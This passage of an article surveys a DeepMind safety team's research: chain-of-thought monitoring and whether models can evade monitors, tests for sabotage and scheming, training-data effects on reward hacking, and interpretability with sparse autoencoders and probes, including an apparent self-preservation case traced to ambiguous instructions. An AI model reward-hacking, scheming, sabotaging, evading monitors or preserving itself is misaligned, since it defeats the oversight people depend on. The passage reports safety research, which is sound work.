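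A second article investigates why simple filters on the example answers fail to give a model the desired safety properties. A third explores training a model on artificial documents written to instil good principles. Shah and colleagues had discussed the opposite danger in 2025. Internet text often predicts that AI will turn against people, and a model trained on it might do so. They cited an experiment in which training a model on documents about reward hacking made it reward-hack more. Removing such text might help, though it could also make the model less useful for safety research.

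The team's work on the reasoning that models write out before answering combines an abstract argument with experiments. Many researchers had dismissed this reasoning because it often doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar report that the team saw this mismatch mostly on easy tasks, where the model didn't need to reason in writing. The team argued that on a hard enough task, a model has to write out its steps, so a monitor can learn something from them. It tested this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. It also developed a mathematical measure, *opaque serial depth*, to estimate how far the argument still holds for new kinds of model. The team has published a roadmap for limiting the harm that a misaligned model could do, in case models' reasoning becomes unreadable.

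The team has since run experiments with some methods that the 2025 paper treated as speculative. Shah and colleagues had suggested placing a model in a realistic situation where a misaligned system would behave differently from an aligned one, and the team has built such tests from real uses of its models. Shah and Farquhar think these tests could catch early, clumsy attempts at sabotage but are unlikely to catch a very competent schemer. They describe most projects for evaluating alignment as either important or feasible, but not both.

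### The turn away from sparse autoencoders

The team also changed course in interpretability, one of its three big bets. In 2024 this work centred on *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks that represent a language model's internal activity using a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature matches something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone of voice. The team had invented two improved designs and released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two small Google models.

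The team measured new sparse autoencoder designs by how accurately they reproduced the model's activity with few features, and ran blinded studies of how easily people could interpret those features. Later it tried sparse autoencoders on a variety of practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

The interpretability group's work on sparse autoencoders was already experimental, but the group has changed how it measures success. Led by Neel Nanda, it now starts from an important problem and tracks its progress on a simpler task that stands in for that problem. It worked on *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and helped to build them into Google's defences against misuse of Gemini. It also investigates suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model had bad intentions. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to preserve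 itself, but the group traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

The team has continued to release sparse autoencoders. Gemma Scope 2 includes them for a newer family of models so that outside researchers can use them. Shah and Farquhar also see interpretability as preparation for models that reason without writing their thoughts down, for which reading the text would no longer help.
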